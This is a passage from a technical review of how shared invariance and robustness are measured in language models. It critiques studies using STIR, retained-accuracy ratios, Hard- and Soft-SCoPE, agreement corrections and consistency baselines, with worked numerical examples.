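| Formula | "representation inversion", as in the original STIR | the target's representations of X with its representations of X′ |
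| Appendix C | the sentence whose representation in the target is closest to the reference's representation of x | the target's representations of X with its representations of X′ |

A faithful adaptation would choose x′ as in the main text and compute CKA as in the formula. The main text compares two models, which plain CKA already does.

The rule in Appendix C has a different fault, because it subtracts one model's vectors from another's. Suppose the pretrained model represents three sentences as 1, 2 and 3, and finetuning adds 10 to each, giving 11, 12 and 13. The two models ignore the same changes. But 11 is the finetuned value closest to each of 1, 2 and 3, so the rule picks the first sentence as the partner for all three. The target then represents X′ as 11, 11 and 11, and CKA becomes 0 ÷ 0. The rule's result therefore depends on how far finetuning has moved the representations as well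 as on what the models ignore. Neerudu and colleagues link to their code, and anyone reusing the STIR figures should check it to see which calculation produced them.

Even in the faithful adaptation, the closest sentence in a dataset may not be very close, a problem that gradient search largely avoids. If a model represents four sentences as 1, 2, 4 and 8, their nearest neighbours, excluding the sentences themselves, have the values 2, 1, 2 and 4. CKA between the two lists is 0.77, although the reference and the target are the same model and should share every invariance. (If a sentence could be its own neighbour, the score would always be 1.) The shortfall depends on how densely the sentences are packed, so scores from samples of 73 WNLI sentences and 5,000 question pairs are not directly comparable. A tester could correct for this by also reporting each model's score against itself.

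The STIR curves resembled the CKA curves on some tasks in all three models, though CKA was sometimes slightly higher. Neerudu and colleagues suggest that this is because CKA overestimates similarity. The dataset search could also cause the gap, since it can lower STIR even for identical models. If the study used the calculation in the main text, the calculation itself produces some of the resemblance between the curves.

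STIR's main advantage over CKA here is that it is directional. STIR(finetuned | pretrained) is low if the finetuned model responds to differences that the pretrained model ignored. STIR(pretrained | finetuned) is low if the finetuned model has learned to ignore differences that the pretrained model responded to. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses this to separate forgotten invariances from newly learned ones in image models, which CKA can't easily do. Neerudu and colleagues describe calculating both directions, but their plots show only STIR(finetuned | pretrained), so the plots cover only forgotten invariances.

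Forgetting isn't necessarily a fault, because if a pretrained model represents "good" and "bad" almost identically, finetuning for sentiment ought to separate them. *SALMAN* (2025) finetuned GPT-2 with more weight on the training examples that its method rated as least robust. On RTE, this raised STIR in layer 12 from 0.286 to 0.339, while CKA hardly changed, from 0.346 to 0.348. Accuracy was similar with and without the extra weighting. The weighting made the finetuned model more similar to the pretrained one, as measured by STIR, but that doesn't establish that it handles edited text better.

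### GPT-2's lead on edited text

The editing experiment used tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The table gives the finetuned models' scores on unedited text. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. STS-B uses the Pearson correlation with human ratings, and the other tasks use accuracy.

| Task | What the model judges | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
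|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.489 |
| SST-2 | whether a review is positive | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 0.831 | 0.721 | 0.859 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.864 |
| QQP | whether two questions are duplicates | 0.888 | 0.877 | 0.887 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.858 |
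| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.917 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 0.651 | 0.637 | 0.616 |

GPT-2 has the lowest score on every task except WNLI.

Neerudu and colleagues made eight kinds of edit: removing nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word; swapping words; adding irrelevant words; changing characters; and switching the gender of words. Their "robustness" score is the retained ratio. By this measure they rank GPT-2 first, T5 second and BERT third, and suggest that GPT-2 may suit tasks with noisy or incomplete input.

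Multiplying each clean score by its retained ratio gives the perturbed score, to within rounding. Nine tasks and eight edits make 72 tests.

| Over all 72 tests | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean score | 0.790 | 0.725 | 0.787 |
| Average perturbed score | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.705 |
| Average drop | 0.091 | 0.060 | 0.082 |
| Average perturbed ÷ average clean score | 0.885 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
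| Tests with the best or joint best ratio | 26 | 50 | 27 |
| Tests with the best perturbed score (approximate) | 22 | 8 | 42 |

GPT-2's score drops the least on edited text, whether the drop is measured as a difference or a ratio, but its average score on that text is also the lowest of the three. On these figures, T5 is right most often, which is normally what someone choosing a model for noisy input would want. Many of the differences are tiny, and 17 of the 50 cases where GPT-2 has the best ratio are ties.

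In the next table, each entry gives the clean score, the perturbed score and, in brackets, the retained ratio.

| Test | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, nouns removed | 0.935 → 0.860 (0.92) | 0.913 → 0.849 (0.93) | 0.936 → 0.870 (0.93) |
| SST-2, characters changed | 0.935 → 0.785 (0.84) | 0.913 → 0.785 (0.86) | 0.936 → 0.786 (0.84) |
| MRPC, characters changed | 0.831 → 0.357 (0.43) | 0.721 → 0.699 (0.97) | 0.859 → 0.558 (0.65) |
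| RTE, nouns removed | 0.641 → 0.538 (0.84) | 0.567 → 0.573 (1.01) | 0.656 → 0.584 (0.89) |

When nouns are removed from SST-2, GPT-2 retains a larger share of its original accuracy than BERT but classifies fewer reviews correctly. When characters are changed, all three models end with nearly the same accuracy, and GPT-2 retains the largest share only because its original accuracy was lower.

On MRPC with changed characters, GPT-2 does best by a wide margin on both measures. The size of the margin may depend on which answer each model defaults to. About two-thirds of MRPC's sentence pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have an accuracy of about 0.67, and one that always answered "not equivalent" would have an accuracy of about 0.33. GPT-2's 0.70 and BERT's 0.36 are close to these values. Changing characters independently in two sentences makes them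 look less alike, which could have led BERT to answer "not equivalent" more often while GPT-2 kept answering "equivalent". Counts of each model's answers would show whether this happened.

The severity of the character edits is also unclear. Neerudu and colleagues replaced characters "with a probability of 0.10", which would alter about 41% of five-letter words if it applied to each character separately. But in their example, "collateral damage finally delivers the goods for schwarzenegger fans", only one of 60 letters changed, giving "delivxrs". That would be unusual with a 10% chance per letter and fits a 10% chance per word much better.

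Neerudu and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded finetuned versions of BERT. Differences in finetuning could account for some of the gap they attribute to the models.

### Scores close to guessing

GPT-2's eight ratios on RTE lie between 0.97 and 1.02, with an average of 1.00. Several are above 1, which Neerudu and colleagues read as better performance under perturbation. RTE has two possible answers, in roughly equal numbers, so guessing gets about 50%. GPT-2 scored 56.7% before perturbation, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

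Removing the nouns should make the task much harder. In one of the paper's examples, a report that a United Nations vehicle was attacked in a Serbian province and a policeman killed loses the vehicle, the province and the policeman. BERT's accuracy fell by about 10 points under this edit and T5's by about 7, while GPT-2's rose by about half a point. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was already making little use of the nouns.

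The ratio also has a different floor for each model. If an edit reduced all three to guessing on RTE, GPT-2 would retain 0.88 of its clean accuracy, compared with 0.78 for BERT and 0.76 for T5. The gains are small. A ratio of 1.02 is a gain of about 1.1 percentage points, while the standard error of GPT-2's accuracy on about 3,000 test questions is 0.9 points.

WNLI is even less informative. BERT's accuracy there is 65.1%, exactly what a model would get by always giving the more common answer, and its ratio is 1.00 under all eight edits, so BERT may be giving the same answer to everything. GPT-2's best ratio, 1.03, amounts to three more right answers out of 146.

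### Edits that make the gold label false

The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and most of the eight edits can change the correct answer. "Amanda carried the package to Pamela" is a grammatical sentence from the dataset. Swapping two words can give "Amanda the carried package to Pamela", which isn't grammatical, but the gold label is still "acceptable". Removing the verb or the last word can also make the sentence ungrammatical.

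After such an edit, almost every sentence in the test is ungrammatical, so a perfect judge of grammar would answer "unacceptable" nearly every time. Its answers would barely correlate with the original labels, so its retained ratio would be close to 0, which Neerudu and colleagues interpret as "not robust".

The low scores on CoLA are therefore ambiguous. With words swapped, BERT retained 0.13 of its clean score, GPT-2 0.16 and T5 0.06. With verbs removed, GPT-2 retained 0.24, against 0.05 for BERT and 0.06 for T5. Neerudu and colleagues call GPT-2 the most robust model on this task, but it may just have been worse at detecting missing verbs. It also performed worst at judging the grammar of unedited sentences.

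Switching gender usually leaves grammar intact, but changing only one word of "Mary hurt herself" can produce "Mary hurt himself". All three models retained at least 0.92 under this edit and at least 0.85 under the edit that added irrelevant words. The second edit adds one word for every ten, which is less than one word for a six-word sentence, so many short sentences may not have changed, depending on the rounding.

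The same problem affects other tasks to a lesser degree. Removing nouns can make a question unanswerable or make two sentences more or less similar. Adding words may also change the meaning. In one SST-2 example, the edit turned "the film tunes into a grief" into "the film tunes into trouble a grief", and BERT's answer went from positive to negative. Because "trouble" is a negative word, the example tests more than whether BERT can ignore irrelevant words.

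GPT-2 still has the highest retained ratio after some of these objections are taken into account. Changing characters, adding words and switching gender are probably the edits that least often change the right answer. With only those three, the ratios are 0.930 for GPT-2, 0.903 for T5 and 0.886 for BERT. With all eight edits but without CoLA, RTE and WNLI, they are 0.932 for GPT-2, 0.920 for T5 and 0.917 for BERT. Much of this remaining lead comes from a single test, MRPC with changed characters. Without that test as well, the ratios are 0.931 for GPT-2, 0.927 for BERT and 0.926 for T5, which are too close to support a ranking.

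Neerudu and colleagues also conclude from ratios near 1 that the models are highly robust to gender bias. But the ratio can be near 1 even when answers flip, if the flips cancel out. Their appendix shows BERT's answer changing from "neutral" to "contradiction" when "him" became "her" in "Jon saw him ride into the smoke" and in the sentence paired with it. They give examples like this for several edits but no flip rates, so we can't tell how common the flips were.

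### Generated text

Neerudu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and T5 on three writing tasks: summarising news articles (XSum), writing a sentence from given everyday words (CommonGen), and writing questions about a passage (SQuAD). They scored the outputs against human-written text using ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 (which counts shared words) and ROUGE-2 (which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words). T5 scored higher than GPT-2 on unperturbed inputs in all three tasks by all three measures.

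Eight edits, three tasks and three measures again give 72 comparisons between GPT-2 and T5. GPT-2 has the higher retained ratio in 37 of them, T5 has it in 24, and 11 are ties. But T5 has the higher perturbed score in about 68, and GPT-2 scores higher only on text without nouns.

Removing every noun from the articles produced one of the largest gaps in retained ratio. GPT-2 kept 0.97 of its ROUGE-1 score and T5 kept only 0.62, but their scores after the edit were almost equal, at about 0.206 and 0.211. GPT-2 had scored only 0.212 on the full articles. Because its score barely fell without the nouns, much of its overlap with the reference summaries may have come from common words that would appear in almost any summary.

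For CommonGen, removing nouns takes away most of what the sentence should contain. The two models retained 0.27 and 0.19 of their ROUGE-1 scores and almost none of their ROUGE-2 scores. A model could do well here only by guessing the missing words, so this is hardly a test of robustness.

GPT-2's clean ROUGE-L score on XSum may be about 5% too high. Removing the last word of the article left GPT-2's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 unchanged but lowered its ROUGE-L by 5%, and swapping words, removing the first word and switching gender produced much the same pattern. An inflated clean score would explain this. GPT-2's clean ROUGE-L is also surprisingly close to its clean ROUGE-1, at 0.209 and 0.212, while T5's are 0.283 and 0.341. Such an error would affect the paper's conclusion that GPT-2 is more robust than T5 at summarisation by ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 but not by ROUGE-L.

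### Which layers the edits affected

Only one part of the study combines edited text with internal representations. Neerudu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's representations of unedited training sentences. They compared its accuracy on clean and edited validation sentences and identified the three layers in each model where the edits reduced accuracy most.

Added words mainly affected BERT's lower layers, while swapped words affected many layers in all three models. The early layers of GPT-2 and T5 showed significant effects, as did some of T5's middle layers. Neerudu and colleagues are inconsistent about BERT, describing its first and last layers as the most sensitive in one place and its later layers in another.

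This analysis ranks the layers within each model but doesn't compare the models. It also measures whether a classifier can still predict the right answer from a layer's representation, not how much the representation has changed. Testing the claim that GPT-2's representations are more robust would require measuring that change in all three models, using the same sentences before and after each edit.

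## Shared invariance measured on a language model's predictions

STIR needs inputs that the reference model represents almost identically, which are hard to find in text. Rawal and Toneva (2024), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, avoid this problem by comparing predictions instead of representations. They look for an edit that barely changes the reference model's output probabilities, then check whether the target model's answer changes.

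### Why inverted text is hard to use

Gradient search on text would mostly produce input vectors that correspond to no word, which is also a problem for definitions of robustness based on embeddings. Rawal and Toneva add that inversion would push the text in arbitrary directions and produce linguistically inconsistent samples. A tester couldn't use a score based on such samples to determine whether two models both ignore typos, for example.

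*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later raised another difficulty for decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which read text from left to right. It proves that in almost all such models, any two different prompts have different representations at the last token. If the search required an exact match there, x′ could only be x itself, and STIR would be 1 for any target that doesn't represent every text identically. The proof sets no minimum distance between representations, so different texts can still match within a tolerance. It also doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

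Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran a gradient search of this kind on GPT-2. For each position in a ten-token passage, they adjusted an input vector until GPT-2's last-layer representation matched that of the original, then tested the nearest real tokens. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of 200 passages exactly. The search mostly returned the original text, whereas on an image model it would yield a strange new picture. However, they matched the representation at every position, and matching one vector per sentence, as STIR does, would constrain the input less. Finding a good input vector also doesn't guarantee finding good text, since in some failures the vector had converged but the token chosen from its neighbours was wrong.

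### Searching for edits that the reference ignores

Rawal and Toneva's method has four steps.

1. Choose one kind of edit. For synonyms, they took replacements from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. For typos, they swapped letters inside a word, leaving the first and last in place.
2. Rule out some changes. They left alone very common words such as "the", words of fewer than four letters, and words that the search had already changed.
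3. Search for the edited text x′, different from x, that minimises L = Σ |m₁(x)ₖ − m₁(x′)ₖ|, where m₁(x)ₖ is the probability that the reference gives to label k. This is twice the total variation. The search is greedy, meaning that it keeps the best change at each step, so it can miss a better combination.
4. Give x and x′ to the target model and compare its two answers.

With BERT as the reference model, the search changed "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie" to "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable film" when using synonyms, and to "a fsat, funny, highly enjoyable movie" when using typos. Some replacements are less exact, such as "too tiresome" for "too slow".

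Rawal and Toneva built the method on TextAttack, a software library for adversarial attacks, but reversed the goal by keeping the edits that affect the reference model least. The reference model's flip rate on these edits is therefore a poor measure of its robustness.

### Hard-SCoPE and Soft-SCoPE

Hard-SCoPE is the share of edits ignored by the reference that the target also ignores:

Hard-SCoPE(m₂ | m₁) = (pairs on which both models keep their answers) ÷ (pairs on which the reference m₁ keeps its answer).

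Suppose the search produces edited versions of ten reviews, and the reference keeps its answer on eight of them. The other two don't count. If the target keeps its own answer on six of the eight, Hard-SCoPE is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the target's flip rate on those eight is 0.25. In general, Hard-SCoPE is one minus the target's flip rate on edits that don't change the reference's answer.

Soft-SCoPE also uses the changes in each model's label probabilities, Δ = m(x′) − m(x). A pair on which the target's prediction flips still scores 0. Any other pair scores between 0 and 1, depending on the distance d = Σ |Δ₁ₖ − Δ₂ₖ| between the two models' changes. Soft-SCoPE is the average of these scores, so it can never exceed Hard-SCoPE.

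Rawal and Toneva use a score that falls linearly with d but don't give its slope. The example below uses 1 − d/2, which stays between 0 and 1 on a two-label task. The reference's probability for "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and the table shows four possible targets.

| Target's probability of "positive" | d | Hard-SCoPE | Soft-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 → 0.65 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.72 |
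| 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the target keeps its answer but loses much of its confidence, and only Soft-SCoPE reflects this loss. Soft-SCoPE is higher when the target's confidence changes in the same way as the reference's, so a target whose confidence stays the same doesn't always score highest. If the reference's confidence had fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, a target whose confidence didn't change would score 0.80, and one whose confidence also fell by 0.20 would score 1.

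### Agreement is a separate quantity

Neither score requires the two models to give the same answer. Rawal and Toneva give the example of two models that detect offensive posts, one for general social media and one for children. The edit replaces "killer" with "slayer" in "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind". The general model accepts both versions and the children's model rejects both, so they disagree on each version, but neither changes its answer because of the synonym.

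Each row of the next table shows one pair of texts. The last row comes from a task with more than two labels.

| Reference's answers | Target's answers | Agree on original | Agree on edited text | Hard-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative, negative | negative, negative | yes | yes | 1 |
| negative, negative | positive, positive | no | no | 1 |
| negative, negative | negative, positive | yes | no | 0 |
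| world, world | sports, business | no | no | 0 |

If every pair looked like the second row, the models would disagree on every answer and Hard-SCoPE would still be 1. On a two-label task where the reference model was 93% accurate, the target model would then be 7% accurate.

Average agreement rates don't determine Hard-SCoPE either. On a two-label task where the edits never change the reference model's prediction, two models might agree on half of the original texts and half of the edited ones. Hard-SCoPE is 1 if the edited texts they agree on come from the originals they agree on, and 0 if they come from the originals they disagree on.

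Agreement has its own complication, because accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. On a two-label task, models with accuracies of 93% and 89.49% would agree on about 84% of texts by chance: 0.93 × 0.8949 for those both get right, plus 0.07 × 0.1051 for those both get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with CAPA:

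CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If these two models agreed on 92% of texts, CAPA would be (0.92 − 0.84) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. This calculation uses only the final answers, but CAPA can also use the probabilities of all the options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower measure, which is how often both models gave the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them got wrong.

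Hard-SCoPE has no similar correction. A target that rarely changes its answer will score highly with almost any reference, whether or not the two are invariant to the same changes. A tester could check this by measuring the target's flip rate on random edits of the same kind. If the target kept its answer after 95% of random synonym swaps, a Hard-SCoPE of 0.96 would be little evidence that it shares invariances with the reference.

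Rawal and Toneva found an extreme case when they compared BERT at different stages of pretraining with the fully pretrained model. They kept each version's weights fixed and trained only a final layer to classify sentiment. The version with no pretraining answered "positive" to everything and was right about half the time, yet its Hard-SCoPE was 1. It agreed with the fully pretrained version on about 80% of texts, because that version also mostly answered "positive". Soft-SCoPE did rise as pretraining went on, but it wouldn't detect every constant classifier, as the last row of the Soft-SCoPE example shows.

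### DistilBERT against BERT

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, trained to imitate it through a process called distillation. Rawal and Toneva finetuned both models on SST-2, the film-review task, and tested them on its 872 test sentences, with BERT as the reference. They also tested them on 2,000 news articles from AG News, which has four topic labels. They generated the edits three times and averaged the scores.

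| Dataset | Edit | Hard-SCoPE | Soft-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Synonyms | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| SST-2 | Typos | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| AG News | Synonyms | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| AG News | Typos | 0.73 | 0.34 |

On unedited SST-2 sentences, BERT's accuracy was 93% and DistilBERT's was 89.49%. DistilBERT changed its prediction on 16% of the typos that left BERT's prediction unchanged, four times its rate for synonyms. The 3.51-point gap in accuracy does not indicate either the 16% rate or the difference between typos and synonyms.

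Rawal and Toneva suggest that both models learned to tolerate word changes during pretraining, by predicting hidden words in the same text, which contained few misspellings. That may be right, but the typos were also harsher edits. BERT's probabilities changed more under the typos than under the synonyms, and a few typos changed its answer even though the search was designed to avoid this. Using a second BERT, finetuned from a different random start, as the target would show how much of the difference comes from the edits and how much from distillation.

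Accuracy was an even worse guide when GPT-2 was the target. GPT-2 was closer than DistilBERT to BERT in accuracy, but DistilBERT agreed with BERT more often and had slightly higher Hard-SCoPE and much higher Soft-SCoPE.

### Model size and the choice of reference

Rawal and Toneva also compared five sizes of BERT, from BERT-Tiny (2 layers) to BERT-Base (12 layers), using synonym edits to SST-2. With BERT-Base as the reference, larger targets were more similar to it by every measure. With BERT-Tiny as the reference, the targets closest to it in size agreed with it most on edited text, but Hard-SCoPE tended to be higher for larger targets, and Soft-SCoPE differed little between targets.

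They conclude that large models share the invariances of models of any size, while small models don't necessarily share those of large ones. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that large models change their predictions less often after any synonym swap. Large models would then score higher with every reference, and the ranking of targets would hardly depend on which reference the tester chooses. The Hard-SCoPE results show roughly that pattern.

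The choice of reference model had a larger effect on the correlation between the measures. The correlation between agreement on edited text and Soft-SCoPE was 0.97 when the reference was BERT-Base and 0.011 when it was BERT-Tiny. Each figure comes from only a handful of models, so neither is precise.

### InstructGPT models

The search needs the reference's probabilities, but Hard-SCoPE needs only the target's answers, so a closed commercial model can be the target. Rawal and Toneva used a finetuned GPT-2 as the reference and OpenAI's InstructGPT models, predecessors of ChatGPT, as targets. To limit the cost, which came to about $55, they replaced words with synonyms in only 100 SST-2 sentences. They asked the model to label each input several times, took the most frequent label as its answer, and used that label's frequency as the probability.

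The smallest model, text-ada-001 (about 350 million parameters), was much less invariant than the larger ones to edits that did not change GPT-2's predictions. Although text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) and text-davinci-001 (175 billion) were both 94% accurate, text-davinci-001 shared more of GPT-2's invariances. With 100 sentences, a Hard-SCoPE of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences between these models could be due to chance.

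Two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had similar accuracy and Hard-SCoPE, but text-davinci-003 had a clearly higher Soft-SCoPE. Rawal and Toneva suggest that finetuning with reinforcement learning, which only text-davinci-003 had, may preserve more invariances. Sampling could also produce such a gap. If a model answers "positive" 80% of the time and the tester draws ten answers, the measured frequency has a standard deviation of 0.13 even when the text stays the same. This noise lowers Soft-SCoPE, especially for models whose answers are more random. Measuring Soft-SCoPE on two sets of answers to the same unedited text would show the size of this effect.

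### Replacing one model with another

A team replacing a model can use the old model as the reference and the new one as the target. A low score for typos but not for synonyms then indicates that the new model has become more sensitive to typos. On the 872 SST-2 sentences, a Hard-SCoPE of 0.96 would leave about 35 flipped pairs to check by hand. Swapping the roles finds edits that changed the old model's predictions but don't change the new one's.

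A new model can score high without being accurate or giving the same answers as the old one. As with STIR, it can also score low without being worse, because the old model's invariances may have been bad. Rawal and Toneva give the example of an image-captioning model that ignores word order. Similarly, a synonym search might change "a cool film" to "a cold film". If the old model ignored the difference, this edit would become part of the test, and a new model that correctly changed its answer would lose points. Checking the flipped pairs by hand would reveal this, but not the cases in which both models wrongly ignored a change of meaning.

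The team also has to generate the edits while the old model is still running, but many teams start too late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, estimates from public GitHub code that 82% of migrations away from retired commercial models came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether an update has broken something).

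Researchers don't appear to have applied SCoPE to newer models. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 models on reworded questions, but it measured each model's stability separately. As evidence that the answers were stable, it reported that McNemar's test found no significant differences between wordings. In its usual form, this test compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, so it can miss flips that cancel out. Model B from the earlier worked example had 110 changes in one direction and 90 in the other, and the test would find no significant difference there either (p ≈ 0.16).

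Other recent studies compare the correctness of old and new versions on the same unedited text. Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably changed if its share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.5 was 1.9 points more accurate overall, but it was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 at judging search results, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

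In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signals that predict such losses in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the new model's confidence, changes in output probabilities and, for some pairs of versions, how far the last-layer representation had moved. No signal was best across all tasks and updates.

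## Experiments that measure stability and accuracy together

Stability tests need many runs per question, so predicting their results from accuracy would save work. Two studies from 2026 differ on whether this is possible. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become consistent once they master a task, and that separate robustness testing may therefore deserve less emphasis. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that a model's accuracy can stay almost the same while its performance on individual questions changes a lot.

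### Consistency on easy and hard datasets

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using 24 versions of every question. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on film reviews (IMDB) to 45% on GPQA, with 92% on BoolQ and 61% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, a straight line predicting output consistency from accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Its slope was 1.05, so each extra percentage point of accuracy went with about one extra point of consistency.

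Most of the relationship between accuracy and consistency comes from differences between datasets. All nine models are accurate and consistent on film reviews, and much less so on graduate-level science. In the published scores, about 87% of the variance in accuracy is between datasets and 13% is between models on the same dataset. This supports the claim that consistency depends on the task, but it is weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on one dataset will also be the more consistent.

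The study contains a counterexample. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, at about 94%, but their consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. This 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also large compared with the line's typical error of about 6 points. On MMLU, the same two models were 6 points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in consistency.

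Models with the same accuracy can spread their errors over different numbers of questions. At 94% accuracy on BoolQ, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each gave about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400. If all of these fell on questions with inconsistent answers, gpt-oss-20b made about three errors per question across 44 questions, while gpt-oss-120b made six or seven per question across 22.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge these differences but consider them modest compared with the overall trend. They also write that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks. On film reviews, however, 6% to 19% of reviews, depending on the model, got a different label in at least one version. The study did not separately control for variation between reruns, so some of those changes may be random.

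### What the random baseline assumes

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare consistency with the random baseline p²⁴, where p is the model's accuracy, to show that consistency isn't just a by-product of high accuracy. At 96% accuracy, the baseline is 0.96²⁴, or about 0.38. The models' consistency exceeds the baseline by an average of 43 points on film reviews and 63 points on BoolQ.

The baseline treats all questions as equally hard, but differences in difficulty are enough to explain gaps of this size. Suppose a model has a 0.999 probability of correctly answering each version of a review for 90 of 100 reviews, and a 0.61 probability for the other ten. Its average accuracy is still 96%. All 24 answers agree with probability 0.999²⁴ = 0.976 on each of the 90 easy reviews, and almost never agree on the ten hard ones. Its consistency is therefore about 88%, which is 50 points above the baseline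 and within the range that the study found for film reviews. The model reaches this level without any special robustness, and it does little better than guess on the ten hard reviews.

The same holds for any mix of difficulties. If question i has probability pᵢ of being answered correctly on each try, the expected share of questions with 24 right answers is the average of pᵢ²⁴. Because the curve x²⁴ bends upwards, that average is never below the 24th power of the average pᵢ, and the two are equal only when every question is equally hard.

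Running each unedited question 24 times would give a fairer baseline. If all the answers agreed on 88% of questions in that test and on 80% when the versions differed, the edits would account for about 8 percentage points of inconsistency.

### Consistent failure

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalyse ToRR, a benchmark of ten table-reading datasets. Its robustness score is one minus the average range of a model's scores on the same question. Across the datasets, the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91.

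Within a dataset, the relationship between performance and robustness depends on how hard the questions are. On WikiTableQuestions, where 14 models scored between 62% and 92%, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.98. On the financial questions in FinQA, the same models scored between 4% and 47%, and the correlation is −0.11. Llama 3.1 8B causes most of this difference. It had the lowest performance on FinQA, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 0.63. A model's scores hardly vary when it fails nearly every version of nearly every question. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation on FinQA rises to 0.61.

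The study also uses the performance drop rate as a check, but the printed formula has the fraction upside down. It divides the original score by the edited score, so the rate is undefined whenever the model gets an edited question wrong. The actual calculation may have used the usual form.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a similar link for prompts. Among 132,000 prompt variations, those with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style. But the paper also describes a 40.7% reduction in performance variance while average performance stayed the same or improved, so stability can improve without a matching gain in performance.

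### Irrelevant context and individual questions

Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text before each question. They made ten passages of 10,000 tokens each from random-letter words such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk". They used up to 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), along with 190 from GPQA. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without a passage and twice with each of the ten passages, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

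For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's average chance of a right answer with a passage minus its chance without one. Zhang and colleagues report three summaries:

- the change in accuracy, which is the average of Δᵢ
- instability, which is the average of |Δᵢ|, ignoring its sign
- worst-tail degradation, which is the average fall among the 10% of questions that fell most.

None of these measures is a flip rate, although the paper's title refers to "prediction flips". They ignore switches between wrong answers. They also average over the ten passages before taking the size of the change, so a question's Δᵢ is zero if five passages help and five hurt equally.

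The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for accuracy. The last two columns include a correction for rerun noise.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
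| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points. As with flips on a yes-or-no question, the gains equal half the sum of instability and the change in accuracy, and the losses equal half the difference. GPT-4.1's gains and losses were therefore about 2.2 points each, while GPT-5.4 gained about 1.3 points and lost about 3.4.

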